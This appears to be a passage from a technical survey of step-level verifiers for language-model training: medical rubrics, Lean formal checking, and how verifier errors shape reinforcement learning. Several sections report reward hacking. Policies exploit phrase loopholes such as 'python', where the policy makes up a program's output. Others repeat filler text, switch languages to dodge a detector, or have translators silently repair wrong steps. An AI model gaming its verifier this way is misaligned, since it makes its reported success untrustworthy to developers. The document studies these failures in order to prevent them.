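The rubric part of the training signal compares a step with others that the policy generated from similar evidence. Its weight is small, so a correct answer usually matters far more than a high rubric score. But when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, only the rubric affects training.

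The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None, with search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Answer reward only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Answer reward and one rubric score per solution | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Answer reward and a rubric score per step (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

This is some of the clearer evidence for step rewards, because the same kind of rubric helped very little when each solution received a single score. The smaller model's gains were broad, but more than half of the larger model's improvement over the answer reward came from one set of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%.

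The rubric scores rose too. For the larger model, the score for acquiring evidence went from 30.2 to 53.9, and the score for assessing the decision from 9.0 to 19.1. These increases are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, since the policy had trained on the same criteria.

### A thyroid nodule under two guidelines

Suppose an ultrasound shows a solid lump, or nodule, in a patient's thyroid. It is 2 cm across and as bright as the tissue around it, with a smooth edge and no suspicious features. A model outputs, "The nodule is 2 cm across, so the patient should have a biopsy."

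The American Thyroid Association's 2015 guideline supports this step because it recommends a biopsy for nodules of this type that are 1.5 cm or larger. The American College of Radiology's 2017 scoring system, TI-RADS, recommends a biopsy only from 2.5 cm and a follow-up ultrasound for smaller nodules like this one. A doctor could defend either recommendation. According to an example in FaithMed's rubric, the association's approach misses fewer cancers, while the college's leads to fewer unnecessary biopsies.

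The grade therefore depends on what the verifier reads and how it settles the conflict.

| Passages | Rule | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Association only | Follow the source | Pass |
| College only | Follow the source | Fail |
| Both | Prefer the newer source | Fail |
| Both | Prefer to miss fewer cancers | Pass |
| Both | None | Up to the model |

The result also depends on when the collection was assembled. A 2016 collection could contain the association's guideline but not TI-RADS, so the step would pass. With a 2018 collection, the same verifier might reject the step, even though the association hadn't changed its advice. Preferring the newest source doesn't solve this, because TI-RADS didn't replace the association's guideline.

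The three verifiers would handle the conflict differently. When Gemini labels steps for Med-PRM, it follows the exam's answer key. Once trained, Med-PRM has no key, so its judgment depends on which passages the software ranked highest. Med-TIV writes its own search query, which can affect the result, since a search for "TI-RADS biopsy size" is likely to return the college's advice. FaithMed gives credit for pointing out the disagreement and explaining the trade-off, whichever recommendation the policy chooses. That is closer to what a careful doctor would do, but FaithMed still gives a much larger reward for a final answer that matches the guideline the exam's author had in mind.

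Old or misleading guidance can easily change a model's answer. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) found in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* that accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3% when models received passages written to support a wrong answer, some presented as excerpts from outdated guidelines. The researchers selected passages that were subtly wrong, so this is close to a worst case, and real outdated guidelines would probably reduce accuracy less.

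### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

FaithMed relies on a small, inexpensive judge model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tests what can happen when the judge is weak. Its verifiers grade finished answers against a list of criteria rather than checking each reasoning step, but the policy earns its reward in much the same way as in FaithMed, by satisfying a model that applies written rules.

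In one study, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on about 92% of both.

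Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as incorrect if all three panel models rejected it. If the verifier newly credited ten equally important criteria and all three models rejected the same four, the rate of incorrect credits would be 40%.

| Verifier and subject | Incorrect share of new credit |
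|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the credit the policy had newly gained. The rate of rejected credit rose with the weak verifier but not with the strong one. If the only cause were that the policy meets the easy criteria first and leaves those that are harder to judge, the rate should have risen with both.

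The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake were nearly the same. In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required warnings. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

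The policies were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark that uses criteria written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak verifier's own reward continued to rise, so a developer watching only that reward would have kept training. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

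The reference is also a panel of three models, which may share blind spots with the verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel members agreed with human experts about as much as human graders agree with one another. Requiring all three to reject a credit also makes the estimate conservative. The main weakness is that the researchers ran each set-up only once, although larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak verifier.

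A strong verifier didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. The panel preferred the policy trained with the strong medical verifier on 85.8% of questions when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for making true claims or leaving out unwanted content. HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance, so a rising score there doesn't guarantee a better answer either.

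Similarly, most of the 15 criteria in FaithMed's rubric are met when the policy writes an explicit statement of some kind, and only one directly checks whether the policy's claims match the passages it cites.

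## Translating reasoning steps into Lean for a formal check

In the methods described so far, a person or a trained model decides whether a step follows. The proof checker Lean applies fixed rules instead, so confident wording doesn't affect the result. But most reasoning is in prose and has to be translated into Lean first, and a bad translation can turn a wrong step into a provable statement.

### What Lean certifies

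A Lean statement lists variables, assumptions and a conclusion. A person or a model tries to prove it by writing a series of commands called tactics. A tactic might split the problem into cases, rewrite an expression or apply a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics. When nothing remains to be proved, the part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false or the translation inaccurate. Researchers call the translation autoformalisation, and its fidelity is how well it preserves the original meaning.

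A failed attempt at a proof is much less informative than a successful one. The statement may be false, or it may have a proof that nobody found. Showing that it is false requires proving its negation, for example with a counterexample.

### Reasoning written in Lean from the start

No translation is needed if the policy writes only Lean. Kim and Yun (2026) trained small theorem-proving models this way in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Each tactic is a step, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors.

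Lean's error reports are exact, but Kim and Yun had to decide how to turn them into scores. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the first faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Training then subtracts from each score the share of proofs in the group that passed. If one proof in four passes, the sound tactics before the first error in a failed proof end up with −0.30, and the rest with −0.35. Every tactic in the successful proof gets +0.75, including any that did nothing useful.

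Kim and Yun added these tactic scores to an ordinary outcome reward. On MiniF2F, a set of formal problems that includes competition mathematics, one model's success rate within 64 attempts rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. The outcome reward alone raised it by about 1.2 points, and the tactic scores alone hardly changed it. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the combined reward made no difference at 64 attempts.

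Only part of this modest gain comes from distinguishing sound tactics from faulty ones. When Kim and Yun gave both the same penalty, results barely changed on MiniF2F and fell by about a point on ProofNet.

They also stopped each check after 15 seconds, so a valid proof could go unrewarded if checking it took too long. OpenAI's labellers worked under a similar time limit. A limit of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than one of 30, which Kim and Yun attribute to training on shorter proofs.

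### One step translated four ways

Prose is harder to grade. The solver in OpenAI's manual who missed a case went from $x^2 + x = 0$ to $x = -1$. The step is wrong because $x$ could also be 0. A faithful translation into Lean is:

```
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x^2 + x = 0) : x = -1 := by sorry
```

This means that for any real number $x$, if $x^2 + x = 0$, then $x = -1$. The word `sorry` marks where the proof should go. An automatic grader can wrongly accept a proof that contains `sorry`, because Lean still finishes normally. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, had to program their grader to reject such proofs.

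The table compares this version with three unfaithful ones.

| Translation | Assumptions | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $x^2 + x = 0$ | $x = -1$ | Disproved by $x = 0$ |
| Added assumption | $x^2 + x = 0$ and $x \neq 0$ | $x = -1$ | Proved |
| Weakened conclusion | $x^2 + x = 0$ | $x \leq 0$ | Proved |
| Repaired error | $x^2 + x = 0$ | $x = 0$ or $x = -1$ | Proved |

Lean checks all four statements correctly. But if the grade depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof, the wrong step passes under three of the four translations.

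The added assumption isn't an obvious mistake. The solver had written "if $x$ is not 0" one line earlier, so a translator that includes each step's context might reasonably carry the condition forward. It is unclear whether the condition still applies to the final answer, which is also why it was hard to say which line of the solution was wrong.

### How often translators repair mistakes

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a translation can change a step's meaning. Silent correction turns a wrong step into a true statement, error induction turns a correct step into a false statement, and semantic drift covers any other change of meaning.

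They found a way to detect the first two without asking anyone to compare texts:

1. Take 12,784 steps from ProcessBench solutions that experts had marked free of errors.
2. Have a language model change each step slightly to make it wrong.
3. Translate both versions into Lean.
4. Have a theorem-proving model try to prove or disprove each translation.

If Lean accepts a proof of the altered step, the translator has probably removed the error. The main uncertainty is whether the altered steps were wrong. Three language models classified 97.8% of them as wrong, and people who checked 219 items mostly agreed.

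In one example, a step starts from $3^x = 5$ and should reach 45, but the altered version reaches 51. Kimina, a model trained for translation, declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. For the unaltered step, Kimina correctly declared $x$ to be a real number.

Cornish and colleagues tested four small specialised translators and four general models. All the specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, generally did this most often, especially on harder problems. This is probably because developers train such models to produce statements that Lean can prove, which helps with proving theorems but makes mistakes harder to find. The general models corrected errors much less often, and Claude Opus 4.7 and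 Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overall failure rates.

These rates are lower bounds, because the prover may miss a proof and the method can't detect semantic drift. As Cornish and colleagues point out, a translator could get a perfect score by turning every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1".

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied a tool of the same name that checks students' proofs. They collected 137 proofs from sessions with 23 students in a university linear algebra course. Two researchers who knew the course compared every step with its Lean translation, and the course instructor settled disagreements.

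| Steps | Number | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

About 97% of the translations were faithful overall, but the failure rate was roughly ten times higher for incorrect steps, where faithful translation matters most for verification.

Twelve of the unfaithful translations had the same cause. A student made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that two matrices no longer had compatible dimensions, and the faithful translation failed to compile in Lean. The software was built to retry after a failed compilation until the code worked, so it fixed the mistake that Lean had detected. It did this although the translator was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

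### Steps that cannot be translated

Some steps have no useful translation. A remark such as "let's check the answer" asserts nothing, and a geometrical argument may be hard to express in Lean. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, allow for this in a system that chooses among several solutions to a problem. (It is unrelated to the fact-checking tool SAFE.) GPT-4o translates each step, and a theorem-proving model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. Each step then receives one of four labels:

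- no check needed
- translation failed
- translated and proved
- translated but not proved

The researchers allow that a step with the last label may still be correct, since the translation may be faulty or the prover may have stopped too soon. The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 translated steps, but on only 72.3% of those about geometry.

The researchers also trained a very small neural network to learn how much each label counts. It predicts whether a solution is correct from the sequence of labels, without the text. Its training data was about 2,000 solutions, which the researchers had marked by comparing the final answers with an answer key. If solutions with many failed translations tend to end in wrong answers, a failed translation lowers the score, even when the step was sound. As with Monte Carlo labels, an answer key therefore influences what counts as good reasoning.

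When Llama 3.1 wrote five solutions to each test problem from MATH, choosing among them by the Lean labels alone gave a correct solution for 55.1% of problems. Using the process reward model from *Math-Shepherd* gave 58.1%, and combining the two gave 60.0%. Formal checking therefore added some information that the reward model lacked, but it was less useful by itself. It also needed about four to eight times as many model calls. Liu, Yuan and colleagues did not use it to train a policy, and they mention the computation required as an obstacle.

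### Having a model score the translation

Another approach is to check the translation before using Lean's result. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding the first error in a written proof. Even a faithful translation can cover too much at once, so the system has to address that problem too. If a proof goes from A to B and from B to C, a strong prover might establish C directly from A and miss a mistake in between.

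FaithSieve therefore splits the proof into small moves and writes out what each one has to establish. The researchers defined ten kinds of requirement. For a case split, for instance, the cases must cover every possibility. A language model translates the requirement into Lean and then scores the translation:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{assumptions}} \times S_{\text{conclusion}}} \times S_{\text{overall}}$$

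The first two scores measure how much of the original assumptions and conclusion the translation preserves. The third covers broader faults, such as a reversed implication. Suppose the model gives the repaired version of the equation step 1 for its assumptions, 0.25 for its conclusion and 0.8 overall. The combined score is 0.4. If a score is too low, the system revises the translation, and if revision doesn't help, it records the step as inconclusive, regardless of what Lean might have proved.

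An added assumption is harder to catch with this formula. The first score measures whether each original assumption appears in the translation, and all of them still do when the translator adds $x \neq 0$. The error can then show up only in the overall score.

The table shows how often different versions found the exact first error, or recognised that there was none, in 350 olympiad-style proofs.

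| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the whole proof directly | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small moves, no formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Formal checks, relaxed fidelity test | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |

With GPT-5.4, formal checks helped only when the fidelity test was strict. With a relaxed test, the system did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 judging proofs on its own, although the gap was only five proofs. The smaller Qwen model gained mostly from splitting the proof into small steps, and the formal checks added about three points.

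These results are good evidence that translation errors matter and that a model can catch many of them. They also mean that FaithSieve's accuracy depends on how well a language model judges whether two texts are equivalent. This task is close to the entailment task that earlier verifiers performed, although comparing a short requirement with a formal statement is probably easier than judging a whole argument.

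### A structured form between prose and proof

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, used formal checks to train a policy. They first asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a Lean proof alongside its prose reasoning about logic puzzles. This rarely produced a useful signal, since the model earned the full reward on only 13.8% of hard puzzles and 4.4% of an even harder set. When Lean did accept a proof, it was often a single command that searches for a proof automatically, such as `simp`. Such a proof may establish the answer, but it does little to verify the steps the model wrote in prose.

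Their method, PRoSFI, requires less of the policy, which never has to write a proof. After its reasoning, the policy lists its steps in a fixed format. Each entry gives the new conclusion in formal language, the premises or earlier steps it relies on, and the rule it uses. A program turns each entry into a small problem for a formal prover. Each entry can cite at most four premises or earlier steps, which discourages large jumps in reasoning.

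In one puzzle, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and Hattie gains respect if she stands up for hers. The conclusion in the first entry is that Hattie stands up for her principles, and in the second that she gains respect. A prover can check each conclusion in moments.

The reward depends on the answer and the checks:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
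| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Right answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The next table compares PRoSFI with an outcome reward and with direct Lean output. Each cell gives the share of right answers, followed by the share with both a right answer and sound reasoning.

| Training | Hard puzzles | Harder set |
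|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.3% / 22.0% | 87.0% / 11.9% |
| Direct Lean output | 92.3% / 33.1% | 83.2% / 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% / 76.1% | 91.9% / 56.1% |

A language model judged soundness, but the gap is too large to attribute to the judge's errors. The researchers checked twenty outputs by hand. They agreed with the judge on all ten from the outcome-trained policy and found it slightly too strict on two of the ten from PRoSFI.

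The formal standard is much stricter than the one in most entailment datasets. In one answer, an outcome-trained model inferred "selfless" from "not self-centred". Many readers would accept that step, so it might pass under Dagan's definition of entailment. It fails in PRoSFI because no premise in the puzzle connects the two words.

PRoSFI also leaves out much of the translation problem. The puzzles come with every premise and possible answer already in formal language, so the policy only has to combine given terms. Nothing checks the formal list against the prose before it, so a policy could in principle earn the full reward for a correct list attached to careless reasoning. The high soundness scores suggest this didn't happen often. To use the method on medical or historical questions, someone would have to supply the formal premises, which would include deciding what "selfless" implies.

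### "Cannot be derived" and "is false"

Chen, Zhou and Zhang removed all puzzles whose answer was "uncertain", so each remaining statement was either provable or disprovable. Most reasoning also includes claims that the premises neither prove nor disprove, and systems differ in how they treat those claims.

A closed-world system treats anything it can't derive as false, just as people reading a railway timetable assume there is no train at nine if none is listed. Lean takes an open-world view, in which a claim counts as false only if someone proves its negation. For example, the premises might be that a person was 18 in 1968 and that states set their own voting ages. Lean could prove neither that the person could vote nor that they couldn't, while a closed-world system would conclude that they couldn't.

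Bao and colleagues encountered this difference when they translated 187 questions from rule-based puzzles that used the closed-world rule into Lean. Lean's results matched 104 of the 105 "true" labels (99.0%), but only 30 of the 82 "false" ones (36.6%).

The clearest case was a group of puzzles from which the researchers had deleted a necessary rule. Suppose the premises are "Anna is a member" and "members may vote". Deleting the second premise changes the puzzle's label for "Anna may vote" from true to false, but Lean can then prove neither the claim nor its opposite. Lean's results matched none of the 20 "false" labels in this group.

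Even the 36.6% agreement on "false" labels may be an overestimate. Eighteen of the 30 agreements came from puzzles with contradictory premises, from which Lean can in principle prove any statement and its negation. Without those puzzles, agreement drops to 12 of 52, or 23%. Contradictions would also be a risk in training, because a policy that introduced conflicting assumptions could get any later step verified.

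Bao and colleagues therefore use Lean only to confirm "true" answers and leave "false" ones to a program that follows the puzzles' own rule. Other systems handle unproved steps differently.

| System | When the prover finds no proof |
|---|---|
| Safe | A small network decides how much it matters |
| FaithSieve | Inconclusive, unless Lean proves the opposite |
| LeanSide | The student sees an error message and decides what to do |
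| PRoSFI | The reward for a right answer falls from 1.0 to 0.3 |

PRoSFI's rule works well for simple puzzles, where a prover can settle nearly every valid step. With harder material, it would penalise correct steps that the prover couldn't prove. LeanSide's prover failed on 40 of the 1,020 correct steps with faithful translations. To keep the tool fast, Guo and colleagues had given the prover a library of small results built around the expected solutions, so students who solved a problem in an unusual way were more likely to see an error message. A policy trained on such grades would learn to follow the expected solutions.

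### Reducing many judgements to one

Despite these problems, the argument for formal checking is strong. Someone who grades a step in prose has to decide what the step assumes, whether those assumptions are available and whether the conclusion follows. With Lean, the grader mainly has to compare a sentence with a formal statement. If graders disagree about the equation step, they can point to "$x \neq 0$" and argue about whether it belongs there. A process reward model would give them only a score, such as 0.7, with no stated assumption to examine.

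LeanSide shows that people can judge whether a Lean translation is faithful without knowing Lean. A language model turns each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics. It doesn't see the student's original text, so it is less likely to hide a bad translation by repeating what the student wrote. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. Some students also found their own mistakes by noticing that the verified version differed from what they had written.

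However, inspection works only if people do it. In three cases, students missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was marked green and they had gone straight to the steps with error messages. Of the 23 students, 20 said they learned nothing more that they needed from reading the Lean code itself.

Training makes the problem worse because there are so many steps to check. In PRoSFI's main training run, the policy wrote at least 61,000 answers, each with several steps. People could inspect a sample, or check a set of formal premises once and reuse it for many questions. For the rest, a model has to judge the translation, as in FaithSieve, and the policy may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

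Some judgements also remain after a perfect translation. Lean doesn't check whether a step is useful or how much work it leaves out, so Guo and colleagues added their own rule. LeanSide counts how many results from the course's marking scheme the prover needed to fill the gaps. If the prover needed more than one for a single step, LeanSide warns the student about a large jump. If it needed more than two to finish the proof, LeanSide marks the proof as incomplete, even though Lean has accepted it.

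## What deliberately introduced checking errors do to training

The effect of most real verifiers' mistakes on a policy is hard to tell because nobody has the correct grade for every answer. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing a task that a program can check exactly. They deliberately corrupt some of the grades, train a policy on the corrupted grades, then use that program to measure the policy's accuracy.

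The effect on training depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors give every wrong answer the same chance of passing and every right answer the same chance of failing, whatever the text looks like. A systematic error depends on something in the text, such as a phrase or a format, so a policy can learn to trigger it or avoid it.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $a$ and rejects right answers with probability $b$. A right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the gap between them is

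$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With an exact verifier, right answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers receive 0, a gap of 1. If the verifier instead accepts a fraction $a = 0.2$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $b = 0.3$ of right ones, right answers receive 0.7 on average and wrong answers 0.2, so the gap falls to 0.5. Over thousands of answers, training still moves towards right answers, but more slowly than with an exact verifier. When $a+b$ reaches 1, the grades contain no information about which answers are right, and above 1 training favours wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this threshold for GRPO and reproduces it in programming experiments.

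GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the slowdown. This division needn't cancel the shrinkage, even when both error rates are equal, because flipped grades are still 0 or 1 and their spread needn't shrink. If half the answers in a large group are right and 10% of the grades are flipped, the average advantage of a right answer falls from 1 to 0.8. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) argues that the division cancels the shrinkage completely when the error rates are equal, which would be true if noise shrank every score by the same factor.

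Still, grading errors can do little practical harm to training. In the same paper's experiments on grade-school mathematics, two training runs with 10% of the grades flipped achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from exact grades. The same noise removed 43% of the benefit of using a verifier to pick the best answer. A single false acceptance can determine which answer is picked, whereas training averages over many grades.

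### Why systematic errors are different

Many training methods include a drift penalty like the one Roit and colleagues used for summaries. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the known formula for the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty:

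$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. With $\beta = 0.25$, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by $e^4$, or about 55, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 100%. The table applies the formula to a question that the starting model rarely gets right.

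| Kind of answer | Before training | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 0.55 | 13% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 2.73 | 65% |
| Rejected | 94% | 0.94 | 22% |

The acceptance rate rises from 6% to 78%, but most of the accepted answers are wrong. Correct answers become more common, but accepted errors start out five times as common as correct answers and are still so at the end, because the verifier rewards both equally.

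This verifier accepts about 5% of the starting model's wrong answers (5 out of 99), but that starting error rate doesn't explain this result. The next table compares it with an exact verifier and with one that accepts wrong answers at random at the same rate.

| Verifier | Correct after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 36% |
| Accepts 5% of wrong answers at random | 31% |
| Always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers | 13% |

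Random errors spread reward across all the wrong answers, so no particular wrong answer gains much. The systematic verifier always gives full reward to the same few wrong answers, and the policy can learn to produce them more often. Random errors also lower the final result here, from 36% to 31%, because they narrow the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training settles where further reward no longer outweighs the added penalty, and a smaller gap moves that point closer to the starting model.

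Weakening the penalty helps only a little. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives only accepted answers, and one in six of them is correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for selection among many finished answers. False acceptances limit how often the selected answer is right, however many answers are available, while false rejections only increase the number of answers needed.

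### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with exact grades.

They then added one kind of error at a time. Some verifiers rejected right answers written in a common format. Others accepted answers that were close but wrong, or any answer containing a chosen word. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

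| Training verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
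| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" means that accuracy rises more slowly but ends at about the same level. That fits Qwen better than OLMo, which finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random. More training might have closed the gap, but the experiment ended after 500 steps.

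In a plateau, accuracy improves and then levels off well below what it reaches with exact grades. When the verifier accepted close answers, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. All the answers to a question then had the same score, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

The two accepted words had very different effects because each led the policy to write a different kind of answer. When it used "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it used "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, since it had no way to run code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The verifier accepted this, so training reinforced inventing results, and the policy lost the arithmetic ability it had started with.

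### Why the error rate did not predict the result

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a phrase, calculate each answer's advantage using exact grades, and average the results:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing phrase $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage under exact grades. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are right more often than other answers. The researchers trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed acceptance. The table shows four of them.

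| Accepted phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"To the result" appears in ordinary worked solutions, so rewarding it led to a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat them without answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign as "reason step by" but half as common at the start. The policy learned to solve the sums without it, so the loophole did almost no harm.

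The overall error rate was also a poor guide to training outcomes in other experiments. A verifier that accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted both. The policy still ended up worse, probably because the errors pushed it consistently in one direction. A verifier that rejected every right answer in English began with a false rejection rate near 100%, yet it only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

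The effect also depends on the model being trained. A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that loophole didn't affect it. The two main models didn't exploit the loophole when an answer containing "python" passed only half the time, probably because solving the sum soon became the more reliable way to earn the reward.

The main patterns held across three runs per setting and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The loopholes were artificial, but policies find similar ones in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the language model judging them tended to accept phrases that only introduce reasoning.

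### When reward rises and correctness falls

In the KL example, correct answers became more common even though accepted errors dominated. In the "python" runs they nearly disappeared. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a paper from September 2026, work out when this happens. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. It falls when

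$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots mean rates of change. For example, suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 60%. The reward has improved by 30 points, but correct answers have fallen from 40% to 32%.

Moya and colleagues identify two reasons why the wrong share might grow. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are. In the simplest case, with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, the more common of the two accepted answers grows relative to the other. Training without a drift penalty could therefore push the five-to-one ratio in the KL example even higher. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely can make accepted errors even more likely, for instance if both use the same format.

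A developer who has only the verifier's grades can't find out whether this is happening. Suppose the same verifier gives identical grades in two situations, but everything it accepts is correct in one and some of it is wrong in the other. The policy would receive the same updates and write the same answers in both, so no monitor that relies only on the training record could distinguish them, however detailed the record is. In the voting example, a verifier that reads only the general encyclopedia passage would give the same grades whatever the voting age in Georgia had been.

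Moya and colleagues prove two further limits. A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't always identify them from the record alone, and no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without losing correct answers. These are worst-case results, and knowledge of the task can get around them. Someone who knows that the word "Certainly" has no bearing on a sum can recognise that loophole immediately, but the verifier's grades don't provide that knowledge.

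The proposed solution is to audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. Each update then makes the audited errors less likely, but leaves out any part of the change that would slow the growth in acceptance. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so whatever probability the errors lose goes to the correct ones.

The researchers tested this on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and when they audited a quarter of them, 95.2% were.

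The recovery is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had first trained the model to make the error that the checker accepted, and to make it often, so the audits had many examples to find. The audits were also exact. An audit of historical or medical reasoning would depend on people who may disagree, and the model would then learn the auditors' standard.

### Errors shared across questions

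In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether it matters if a verifier makes the same mistake on many questions. They used single-digit multiplication and a model with about 100,000 parameters, which let them calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. For each of 64 questions, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors constant.

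| Accepted wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| Different for every question | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same for all 64 questions | 16.0% | 84.0% |

All the questions share one set of model weights, so what the policy learns from one question affects its answers to the others. If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on only one question, training on the other 63 discourages that answer, but nothing discourages it if the checker accepts it on every question. When each question had its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing the error no longer mattered.

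The last row is an average of ten runs that varied widely, and in the median run the wrong share fell slightly, to 11%. At three times the learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while the errors specific to one question still declined.

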